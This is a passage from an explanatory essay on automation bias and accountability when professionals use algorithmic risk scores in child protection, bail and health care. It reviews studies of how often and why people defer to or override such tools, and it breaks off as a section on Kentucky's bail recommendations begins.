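# When algorithmic decision support becomes the decision: automation bias and accountability in welfare, health care and criminal justice

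## When does advice from a tool become the decision?

A decision support tool is software that gives a score, a prediction or a recommendation to a professional, who formally makes the decision. Doctors, judges, police officers, social workers and the staff of benefits offices and health insurers all use these tools. Supporters hope to combine the consistency of software with a person's knowledge of the individual case, and to keep someone answerable for the result. Legislators have widely adopted this idea. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that their drafters rarely cited evidence that people can provide the required oversight. Studies of real workplaces have found that staff in some offices hardly ever depart from the tool, while staff in others largely ignore it.

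Suppose a teacher calls a child protection hotline about a pupil who keeps arriving hungry and unwashed. The hotline worker has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the family or close the report. She has the teacher's account, she can look up the family's records, and her screen shows a score of 18 out of 20. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool of this kind in August 2016, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how it worked in its first seventeen months.

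The 18 is a risk score, a number or category that software computes from recorded data to indicate how likely an unwanted outcome is for a person. Allegheny's tool covers two outcomes: that the authorities later remove the child from home, and that someone reports the child again. The software sorts its estimated probabilities into twenty equal groups, so an 18 means that a child's estimated risk is higher than that of about 85% of the comparison cases, not that the risk is 18%. If removals are rare, a child who scores 18 may still have a low probability of removal.

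### From information to a default

The number does not specify what the worker should do. Several steps separate the county's records from an investigator's visit, and agencies differ in how many they automate. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, describes an older scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens with four stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the hotline, it helps to divide the middle stages more finely.

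The software first gathers information. The county holds hundreds of data elements about the people in a report, more than anyone can read during a call. The software can't use anything that nobody recorded, such as the hesitation in the teacher's voice. It then computes its prediction, in this case the score, from the information it has gathered.

A recommendation is a stated course of action derived from the score, such as "investigate" or "release". Somebody has to pick the threshold at which a score leads to a given recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, call that choice normative rather than empirical. Data cannot settle whether a 35% chance of reoffending is "high". The Public Safety Assessment, which judges in dozens of American jurisdictions see when they decide on bail, separates the score from the recommendation.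 Its scores for missing court, new crime and new violent crime follow the same formula everywhere. Each jurisdiction then turns the scores into a recommendation using its own framework, which reflects local circumstances and values. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe another gap in *Triage Score*. A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, but people tend to read a high score as a reason to intervene. Suppose two defendants have the same score because they are equally likely to commit a crime if the judge releases them without bail. Cash bail might prevent the crime in one case and make no difference, or even make things worse, in the other. Similarly, a hotline worker may understand a family's high score and still reject the recommendation because they think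 a visit would achieve little.

The next consideration is the default, the outcome that takes effect unless someone acts to change it. In *Humanwashing*, which criticises loose talk of a "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) ask whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or waits until somebody tells it to act. A hotline could use either design with the same score on the screen.

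The last step is a default that a worker cannot change alone. In Allegheny, if the removal model gave any child in the family a score of 18 or more, the report was labeled "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The screen showed the highest score from either model, so a worker could see an 18 that came only from the re-report model and did not trigger the rule. Despite the word "mandatory", staff could still override the tool, meaning they could depart from its recommendation or default.

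Each of these steps makes it harder for the worker to disagree, even though the worker learns nothing new about the child. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) formally models part of this difficulty. In its model, a recommendation supplies information and also sets a reference point, and a professional who departs from it and errs suffers an extra personal loss. A doctor who skips a test for a patient with a high predicted risk fears that loss. As a result, professionals in the model follow the tool more often and use less of their private knowledge in the decision. The model shows that the mechanism is coherent, but only observation can establish how strong it is in a given office.

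A tool's output becomes the decision when it settles the case in practice, even though a person is formally the decision-maker. Whether this happens depends on how people use the output as well as on the formal procedure. A score alone can settle cases if hurried staff treat every high number as an order. A rule that supervisors must approve closing a report may matter little if they readily agree. The law has its own tests for when a score counts as a decision.

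### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including evidence that the output is wrong. The idea comes from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

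Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the professional acts on wrong advice. For example, the worker sends an investigator because the software wrongly scored the case 18, although the file shows nothing worrying. In an omission error, the professional misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, the worker closes a report scored 3, although its details would have alarmed her had she not seen the score.

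Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means discounting a tool's output even where it is more accurate than one's own judgement, often after seeing the tool make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task affects which tendency is more common. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle know it, and aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, where every forecaster is bound to be wrong sometimes. The same person can also show both tendencies. In selective adherence, a professional follows the tool mainly when its advice fits what he or she already believes, including stereotypes. An office's average rate of following the tool may therefore describe none of its cases well.

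### What an agreement rate hides

The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the tool's output, is a poor guide to who is deciding, though it is the figure offices can most easily produce. An experienced worker and a decent tool will often reach the same answer separately, and every such case counts as agreement. Raji and Liu (2025) formalize this point in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, where a judge always agrees with recommendations at least as often as the judge defers to them.

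Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance only over the cases in which the two would have differed:

reliance = Pr(final decision matches the tool | unaided judgement differs from the tool)

Suppose two hotline offices, North and South, each handle 100 reports with the same tool, and in each office the final decision matches the tool's recommendation 95 times. Suppose also that we know what the staff would have decided without the tool, and that whenever they would have made the decision it recommended, they still did.

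| Invented example, 100 reports per office | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final decision matches the tool | 95 | 95 |
| Unaided judgement would have matched | 94 | 70 |
| Unaided judgement would have differed | 6 | 30 |
| Of these, staff went with the tool | 1 | 25 |
| Reliance | 17% | 83% |

The tool changed one outcome in North and 25 in South. When staff and the tool disagreed in South, the final decision followed the tool five times out of six. An auditor who saw only the 95% figure would call the offices identical.

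Now suppose that each report has a right answer, either to investigate or to close, and that the tool is wrong in 10 of the 100 reports. Each office made only 5 overrides. Even if every override corrected an error, 5 errors would remain, however careful or unbiased the staff were. If the staff instead overrode 5 correct outputs, they would add 5 errors to the tool's 10, for a total of 15. The override rate therefore limits the possible number of errors but gives little indication of whether staff are catching the right cases.

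South's unaided staff would have differed from the tool on 30 reports. The tool was wrong on only 10, so the staff would have been wrong on at least 20 of those 30. By deferring, South went from at least 20 errors to at most 15. The tool is very nearly deciding South's disputed cases, and families are better off on the whole. How much a tool decides in practice is therefore a separate question from how well it decides. Guo and colleagues build this distinction into their framework by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information. They then separate the loss from following the tool too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

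Experimenters measure reliance in several ways, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common ones. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed their decision to match the system's, so it is a practical measure of reliance as defined above. Neither fraction depends on whether the advice was right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe two measures that do. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the tool's answer when the tool is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their own answer when the tool is wrong.

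An older convention, still common in the experiments reviewed, counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. It has the same flaw as the agreement rate, because it counts people as over-reliant even if they would have made the same mistake alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes the general point that nobody can separate reliance from an outcome that would have happened anyway without measuring how people perform before they see the advice.

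### How researchers estimate the missing judgement

Outside laboratory studies, offices rarely record what a professional would have decided without the tool. Researchers have to reconstruct that decision, and each method of doing so is incomplete.

The most direct way to find out whether advice changed someone's decision is to ask for their answer before and after they see it, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. This shows how often each person switched to the advice (the switch fraction). But it changes the behaviour under study, because it makes people form their own answer, a step they might otherwise skip. The experiments are also weak evidence about social workers or judges, because 20 of the 22 recruited novices, often crowd workers.

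To test whether people catch a tool's errors, researchers decide in advance which advice will be wrong and watch who follows it. They need a comparison group without the tool, because people miss things unaided as well. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, had such a group. It reports that when the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no software. Researchers can attribute only that excess to the tool. The weakness of such experiments is that their conditions are artificial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Such a study can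 show that wrong suggestions mislead trained readers, but its figures don't carry over directly to a clinic with a real product and a different error rate.

In a randomised access study, researchers randomly select the real cases in which the professional sees the tool's output, and the remaining cases show how the professional decides without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received the Public Safety Assessment's bail recommendation in a random subset of hearings. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the hearings where the judge saw it and in about 70% of those where the judge did not. The 75.5% figure alone would overstate the judge's deference, because seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard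 error of 2.0.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) turns such a difference into a rough reliance figure for datasets that lack first answers. It divides the shift in the advised group by the share of the control group that disagrees with the advice, which is the most the advice could change. In Dane County that share was about 30%, so the recommendation produced a little under a fifth of the possible change. This is a net figure, so if the recommendation pushed the judge towards it in some cases and away from it in others, the two effects partly cancel.

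Trials that randomise whether judges see a score have two other difficulties. The first is the selective labels problem. If a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done without it, so it is hard to say which recommendations were wrong. The second, raised by Raji and Liu, is that judges who see scores in only half their hearings may disregard them to treat all defendants alike, or may apply what they learned from the scores in hearings without them. A county that showed the score in every case might then see a larger effect than the trial measured. In Raji and Liu's models, judges may also respond less to the tool after a long run of "high risk" outputs or after watching it fail. The size of the measured effect therefore depends partly on choices the experimenters made.

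Researchers can compare decisions before and after a tool's introduction without running an experiment, by recomputing what the tool would have shown in the earlier months. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers sent investigators in 58% of the reports that would have met the approval rule before the tool was introduced, and in 71% afterwards. Here too, most of the apparent compliance predates the tool. Something else that changed in the same month could explain the increase. They saw no shift in county policy or in the kind of calls, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A software fault also caused the county's system to show some wrong scores, which gave researchers a rare chance to study errors they had not planted.

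Error in a forecast needs careful definition. A child with a score of 18 may come to no harm without the score being wrong, just as a dry day does not refute a 60% chance of rain. A miscalculated score is more plainly wrong, because the software did not compute what its designers intended.

All these designs count decisions, and none shows how people reached them. To study that, researchers use recorded discussions and interviews. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised access to a risk score across 4,681 child protection cases and also analysed the notes that teams typed while they discussed each family. Access to the score changed what the teams wrote about, and they seemed to give more attention to matters that the score did not cover, such as family structure and recent changes at home. This change, which an agreement rate could not have detected, suggests a way for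 a tool to influence decisions without anyone following its advice. However, notes contain only what somebody thought worth typing.

Interviews depend even more on what people choose to report. Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States for *From satisficing to artificing*. Nine described weighing the tool's output alongside their own judgement, some ignored it, and outright deference was rare. Two of the four sites had not yet put the tool into everyday use, so some answers describe what practitioners expected to do. People who defer without noticing would also be unlikely to report it.

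## Why do trained professionals accept a tool's wrong advice?

Psychologists first studied this kind of deference in pilots. Airlines and regulators had pushed for automation because they traced many accidents to human error, and by the 1990s flight computers were navigating, calculating fuel-efficient routes and monitoring for faults. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues used a flight simulator to stage an emergency in which the automatic monitor showed a fault in one engine and the ordinary instruments showed a fault in the other. Mosier then joined Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, in a research programme on what they called automation bias.

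People overlook things on instrument panels even without automated aids. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested whether such aids contribute to the errors. Eighty students flew a simplified simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. There were 100 such events over eight short flights. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events on the screen and told them what to press. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction on another six occasions. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and had told them that the gauges and map were always right.

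Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion section gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six leave 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen each time. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

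The aid still helped overall. Aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and unaided students to about 84, because the aid was so useful on the 88 events where it worked. The students followed its wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time.

Skitka published the experiment with Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it to the industry as a warning about modern cockpit design. The participants were students, but Skitka mentions a parallel simulator study in which professional pilots made the same kinds of error.

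Researchers studying how people monitor automated plant and aircraft systems had already described a related problem, complacency, in which operators watch a usually reliable system too little. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined complacency and automation bias in a model based on attention. An operator with several tasks cannot attend fully to all of them. It is sensible to watch a system that rarely fails less closely, so attention drifts to the tasks that must be done by hand. Usually nothing goes wrong, and the operator learns that watching less closely is safe. When the system does fail, the operator either has not looked at the instrument that would have revealed the failure or has looked without taking it in. Romeo and Conti (2025) report in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, that researchers still disagree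 about whether complacency and automation bias are one phenomenon or two.

### How a wrong score gets through

If a hotline worker sends an investigator because of a wrongly computed score of 18, the agency needs to know how the mistake happened to prevent the next one. It could have happened in at least five ways.

A professional may accept a tool's wrong advice because she hasn't opened the file. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls this weak automation bias, in which the user follows the tool without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the user knows the evidence and follows the tool anyway. A log of what she opened would help tell the two apart, and so would putting the contrary evidence directly in front of her. If she made the error only because she didn't check, she should then stop making it.

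Skitka tested this with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined that they were pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly chose the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. A version about a car's warning system, with 69 other students, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than weighed them and dismissed them. That seems right for the simulator, but the students were told exact reliabilities and had nothing else to do, whereas a hotline worker isn't given exact reliabilities and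 has other work to do.

Another possibility is anchoring. The worker reads the whole file, but she starts from 18 and doesn't adjust far enough. Researchers usually test for this by varying whether people see the tool's advice before or after forming their own view. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, participants judged whether a defendant was guilty, and those who saw the software's wrong assessment first were more likely to agree with it. Failure to check is a poor explanation if both groups read the same evidence. But the test has a flaw, because people who must answer before seeing the advice also have to think first. A cleaner test would show the worker a number she knows is random. If it still moved her estimate toward it, neither trust nor saved effort could be the reason.

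A tool's output can also change how professionals interpret the evidence. Suppose a file says that a mother would not open the door to a visitor. She may have been frightened, or she may have been hiding something, and a worker who sees a risk score of 18 leans towards the second reading. To detect this, a researcher could show workers the same note beside a high or a low score and ask what the note indicates before asking for any decision. Anchoring alone would shift their final estimate but not their interpretation of the note. The effect on interpretation should also fade as the evidence becomes clearer, so Skitka's scenarios cannot rule it out, because a gauge that reads "normal" leaves nothing to interpret. Romeo and Conti see signs of this effect in an experiment where the advice prompted doctors to look for evidence that supported it.

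Professionals may also accept wrong advice to save effort, since a file can take twenty minutes to read and a score takes a second. If so, they should rely on a tool more when its advice is harder to check, even if its record stays the same. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera supports this. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, it concludes that people place more undue trust in automation when its output is harder to verify. Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose ingredient substitutions with a software adviser, and made some of them do extra mental work, for example by answering before they saw the advice. These participants accepted less wrong advice than people who received the advice with an explanation, but they liked the system less. The benefit was greatest among people who enjoy demanding thought.

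Skitka's first experiment fits this account less neatly. Students with the aid reported as much effort as those without it and found the task equally hard. They were also no better at following the target with the joystick, so any attention they saved did not improve their tracking. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors, and the correlation with obeying wrong instructions was 0.66. The students may have regarded monitoring as the aid's job, which is different from finding it tiring. But they answered these questions after the flights, and the analysis included only 39 students.

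Finally, workers may come to trust a tool through experience. If the last forty scores looked right, a worker has some reason to accept the next. The file takes as long to read on her fortieth day as on her first, so if she relies on the tool more over time, that suggests trust rather than a wish to save effort. Researchers can test this by planting the same error early for some users and late for others. Nourani and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 116 people, varying whether they saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated what it could do.

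Greater accuracy can therefore make staff less vigilant, which offsets some of the benefit. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and staff catch half of the errors, so 5 get through. If an improved version is wrong in only 4 cases but staff have stopped checking, all 4 get through, just one fewer than before.

These causes can reinforce one another. People who trust a tool have less reason to check its advice, and people who don't check rarely find the errors that would reduce their trust.

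### What experience, workload and training change

The older standard reference is a 2012 systematic review of conventional computer aids by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. As Romeo and Conti summarise it, a general disposition to trust is the strongest driver of automation bias, while experience and confidence in one's own judgement protect against it. They also report that the review found that workload, complexity and time pressure increase the bias. Romeo and Conti themselves examined studies from 2015 to 2025 of newer systems, with a total of 19,774 participants.

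Their review supports the point about experience, since it found professional experience to be the most consistent protection, but experts remain vulnerable and confidence does not protect novices. In one study, 150 senior executives choosing research investments overestimated the reliability of software advice because it seemed objective. Mosier and colleagues even found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. This would make sense if trust grows with use, because people who have spent years in a job have usually spent years using its tools. In experiments, wrong advice has also misled experienced clinicians, though the interpretation of those results is disputed.

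Knowing the subject and knowing about AI seem to protect people separately from accepting wrong advice. Dikmen and Burns gave some of their 40 student participants background knowledge about lending, and these students relied less on wrong predictions about loans. Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 people identify aircraft with advice from software. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject the advice, people who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable struck the best balance. A short introductory course could conceivably move staff from rejecting a tool's advice to relying on it too much.

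Lyell and Coiera report that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it depends more on mental load than on the number of tasks. Taking other calls away from the hotline worker may therefore do little to reduce the bias if the file remains too complicated to check against the score. The newer experiments mostly show that difficulty and time pressure increase reliance, though not on every task. Cao and colleagues found that people resisted wrong suggestions on spatial puzzles even when short of time.

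Skitka's second experiment tested training with 144 students who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Students told, as usual, that they *could* check the aid against the gauges followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they *must* check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. No training reduced omission errors. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction reduced either kind of error.

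More than two decades later, Kupfer and colleagues found a similar pattern among 93 people choosing job candidates. Telling them that the software might err made them check more, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Describing the failure seems to help people more than ordering them to be careful. Omission errors are harder to train away, probably because a missing alert gives people no cue to check.

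Romeo and Conti's conclusions need some caution because the studies they review most often count any agreement with wrong advice as automation bias, even if the person would have made the same mistake without the tool. Novices make more mistakes on their own, so experience may appear to reduce automation bias partly because experienced people are better at the task.

### Would people follow a human expert just as readily?

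Most of these experiments compare people who have a tool with people who have no advice, or compare responses to right and wrong advice. Neither comparison can show whether people defer to machines in particular, because they might accept the same advice from a consultant.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, compared responses to algorithmic and human advice in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The scores always conflicted with the evaluations,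 because the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted how many participants followed the score and dismissed her.

In the second and third experiments they also varied her surname to test selective adherence. It was a typical Dutch name for some participants and El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for others. For that comparison they used only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

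| Share who dismissed the lowest-scored teacher | Score from algorithm | Score from human expert | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Experiment 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Experiment 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

People did not follow the algorithm significantly more often than the expert in any of the experiments, and the civil servants followed it less often, by a statistically significant margin. Whether the score was attributed to the algorithm or the expert, most participants overrode it and dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

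This is good evidence that the word "algorithm" has no special authority in such a setting. It is much weaker evidence about offices where staff use a tool every day. The score and the contrary evidence appeared side by side in a small table, as in Skitka's scenarios, so participants did not have to look for the contrary evidence. Each participant decided only once, with no run of correct scores to build trust, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that repeated experience with a good system could increase deference. It is also unclear whether overriding the score was wise. Anyone who believed the 95% figure had a strong reason to follow the score, so the results may partly show people discounting good advice, whether or not it was attributed to an algorithm.

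The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. In the second experiment, the gap between the surnames was significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.042) but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the gap came from participants who thought a human expert had produced the score. Of these, 12.9% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 6.2% the one with the Dutch surname. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The researchers had predicted that an algorithm would worsen the bias, because people would feel free to act on a prejudice when the advice seemed neutral. The gap was instead smaller with the algorithm, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

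The surname effect reversed among civil servants. The survey took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, aided by a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of benefits fraud. A third of the participants mentioned the case unprompted when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible. Civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant aversion to the algorithm's score. But the participants belonged to a panel with government links, and they may have given the answers they thought looked best.

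Other experiments also provide evidence of selective adherence. In experiments by Green and Chen, discussed by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, lay participants predicting whether defendants would reoffend followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. Romeo and Conti cite experiments on police officers and on mental health diagnosis in which people mainly accepted advice that fitted their own judgement. Reviewers who do this will overlook a tool's errors when they match their own, so the tool's bias and the reviewer's can add up even in an office where staff often override the tool.

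Some experiments find that people defer more to machines than to other people. Klingbeil and colleagues had 319 people play a game in which they decided whether to trust a partner with money, using advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Participants relied more on the AI advice, even when it contradicted what they could see of the partner's past behaviour. In a study of 45 people, Duan and colleagues identified a mechanism that could be specific to machines. People tend to carry trust over from one AI system to the next, but rarely assume that one colleague is reliable because another was.

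Whether people defer to a tool seems to depend on the task and on their history with such tools, and the evidence does not support a general claim that people defer to machines. American courts are a clear counterexample. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them.

The question matters legally in public administration because European law relies on human oversight to catch a system's mistakes. Romeo and Conti cite Ruschemeier and Hondrich's *Automation Bias in Public Administration* (2024) for the view that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act deals adequately with automation bias in decisions that people and software share. Experiments with students and survey panels can only partly show how large this legal gap is, because their participants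 had no supervisor to answer to if they overrode the tool and turned out to be wrong.

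## How do workplace rules and fear of blame favour following the tool?

A professional can notice that a tool is wrong and follow it anyway. Suppose the hotline worker has read the file, questioned the teacher and concluded that the score of 18 overstates the danger. In most of the experiments above, she would simply choose the other answer. At work, she also has to justify her decision to a supervisor, get through the day's other calls, and answer for it if she closes the report and the child is later harmed. These pressures can affect what she does even though they have no bearing on whether the score is right.

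### What an override costs

The most ordinary obstacle to overriding a tool is lack of time. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people may "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to reach their own. Time pressure can stop people from noticing an error, and it also makes it harder to act on one they have noticed. Suppose a worker handles 30 reports in a seven-hour day, or 14 minutes each. If agreeing with the tool takes one click and disagreeing takes ten minutes of writing and waiting, five overrides use up the time for three or four other reports. A colleague with five reports a day could follow the same override process without much trouble.

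Many procedures require extra work only from people who disagree with the tool. Allegheny's rule, for example, required approval to close a high-scoring report but not to investigate it. Defaults that involve no software can work the same way. For certain drug charges, the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) require a judge to give reasons in a written order for refusing pretrial release, but not for granting it. There is a good case for such rules, since written reasons give a reviewer something to check and a supervisor may stop a careless override. But no one examines careless agreement, and the office does not learn whether the people who agreed had opened the file.

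Performance targets also discourage overrides if managers tie them to the tool's output. A worker who is allowed five overrides a month and has already made five has a reason to follow the tool in the next case, however wrong its recommendation looks. Like the paperwork, the target deters correct overrides as much as mistaken ones.

A worker is blamed only if something goes wrong and someone finds out. If she followed the tool, she can point to the score and to the agency that bought the software. If she overrode it, the record shows that she was warned and disregarded the warning. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

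### A small model of blame

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the professional's probability that the tool is wrong in the case at hand. Let *F* be the personal cost of an error made by following the tool, and *O* the personal cost of an error made by overriding it. If she follows, she expects to pay *pF*. If she overrides, she is in error only when the tool was right, so she expects to pay (1 − *p*)*O*. Following is personally cheaper when

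*pF* < (1 − *p*)*O*, that is, when *p* < *O* / (*O* + *F*).

If both errors are equally bad for her, the threshold is 50% and she goes with whichever answer she thinks more likely. With *O* = 10 and *F* = 4, the threshold is 10/14, so she follows the tool unless she is more than about 71% sure that it is wrong. If she is 60% sure, she follows advice she thinks is probably wrong. She has judged the evidence without favouring the tool, so this is not automation bias. Training her to spot errors would not change her decision unless it made her more than about 71% sure.

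Paperwork and targets add a burden *c* to every override, right or wrong. The threshold becomes (*O* + *c*) / (*O* + *F*). With *c* = 1, it rises to about 79%. With *c* above 4, she is better off following the tool even when she is certain that it is wrong, because overriding it is more trouble to her than the blame for following it.

The penalty the worker faces also depends on what the tool recommends, since some mistakes are easier to see than others. If she closes a report and the child is hurt, the error is obvious. A needless visit distresses the family, but newspapers rarely report it. Suppose her penalty for missed harm is 10 if she overrode the tool and 4 if she followed it, and her penalty for a needless visit is 1 either way.

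| Invented example | Cost of wrongly following (*F*) | Cost of wrongly overriding (*O*) | She follows unless surer than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool recommends "investigate" | 1 (needless visit) | 10 (missed harm) | 91% |
| Tool recommends "close" | 4 (missed harm) | 1 (needless visit) | 20% |

The same worker would look deferential in one kind of case and sceptical in the other. If the penalty for missed harm was 10 even when she had followed the tool, the threshold for "close" would drop from 20% to 9%. Protection from blame therefore matters most when the tool recommends the lenient course.

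*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* derives similar thresholds for a defendant's risk. Suppose a judge counts a needless detention as a loss of 1 and a release that ends in a new crime as a loss of 4. The judge should release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If releasing someone against a "detain" recommendation adds a loss of 5 when that person commits a crime, the limit drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. This extra loss leads the judge to detain a defendant whose risk they put at 15%, even though that estimate already takes the tool's information into account. The paper attributes the extra loss to fear of audits and backlash, and also to loss aversion, in which people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. It suggests that designers have the tool recommend detention less often, or make no recommendation when it is least certain.

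### Is agreement always the safer choice?

Evidence on how people assign blame only partly supports the model's assumption that *O* is larger than *F* for the same harm. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers rated how far responsibility lay with an adviser rather than with the person who took the advice. When someone followed selfish advice, the average rating was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. AI advice therefore shifted nearly as much responsibility as human advice did, though the study concerned selfishness, not professional error. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a laboratory experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people could shift blame more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to another person. The results may differ because people who take advice still make the choice themselves rather than leaving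 it to the machine. *Computer Says No* also reports that people often judge professionals more harshly for using decision support, especially after mistakes, which would raise *F*.

Following a tool can also be embarrassing. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) paid 220 Americans to identify blurred images over 50 rounds. In each round they answered, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. Afterwards, they all had a short video call with Almog to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that he would also compare their switching rate with the average. This group switched 4.5 percentage points (about 10%) less often and was 2.7 points less accurate, although only accuracy earned them money. They apparently expected frequent switching to look lazy or incompetent. The review carried no penalty for switching often or rarely, so it resembles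 workplace monitoring of agreement rates with no stated target.

Almog suggests management can remove this stigma. In the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, managers encouraged staff to consult the score in team meetings and trained them on what information they had that the software lacked. Organisations can also make a tool easy to ignore. In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss attributes Pennsylvania judges' neglect of a sentencing tool to county customs about presentence reports, changes the state's sentencing commission made after years of resistance, and poor communication with judges. Judges can't be blamed for overriding a tool if its output never becomes an expected part of the file.

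### Kentucky's bail recommendations

A recommendation may change decisions by changing their personal consequences for the official who makes them. To test this, a researcher has to separate the recommendation's effect from that of the prediction behind it. Agencies usually introduce both on the same day, but Kentucky introduced them at different times, and Albright used the gap to study about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

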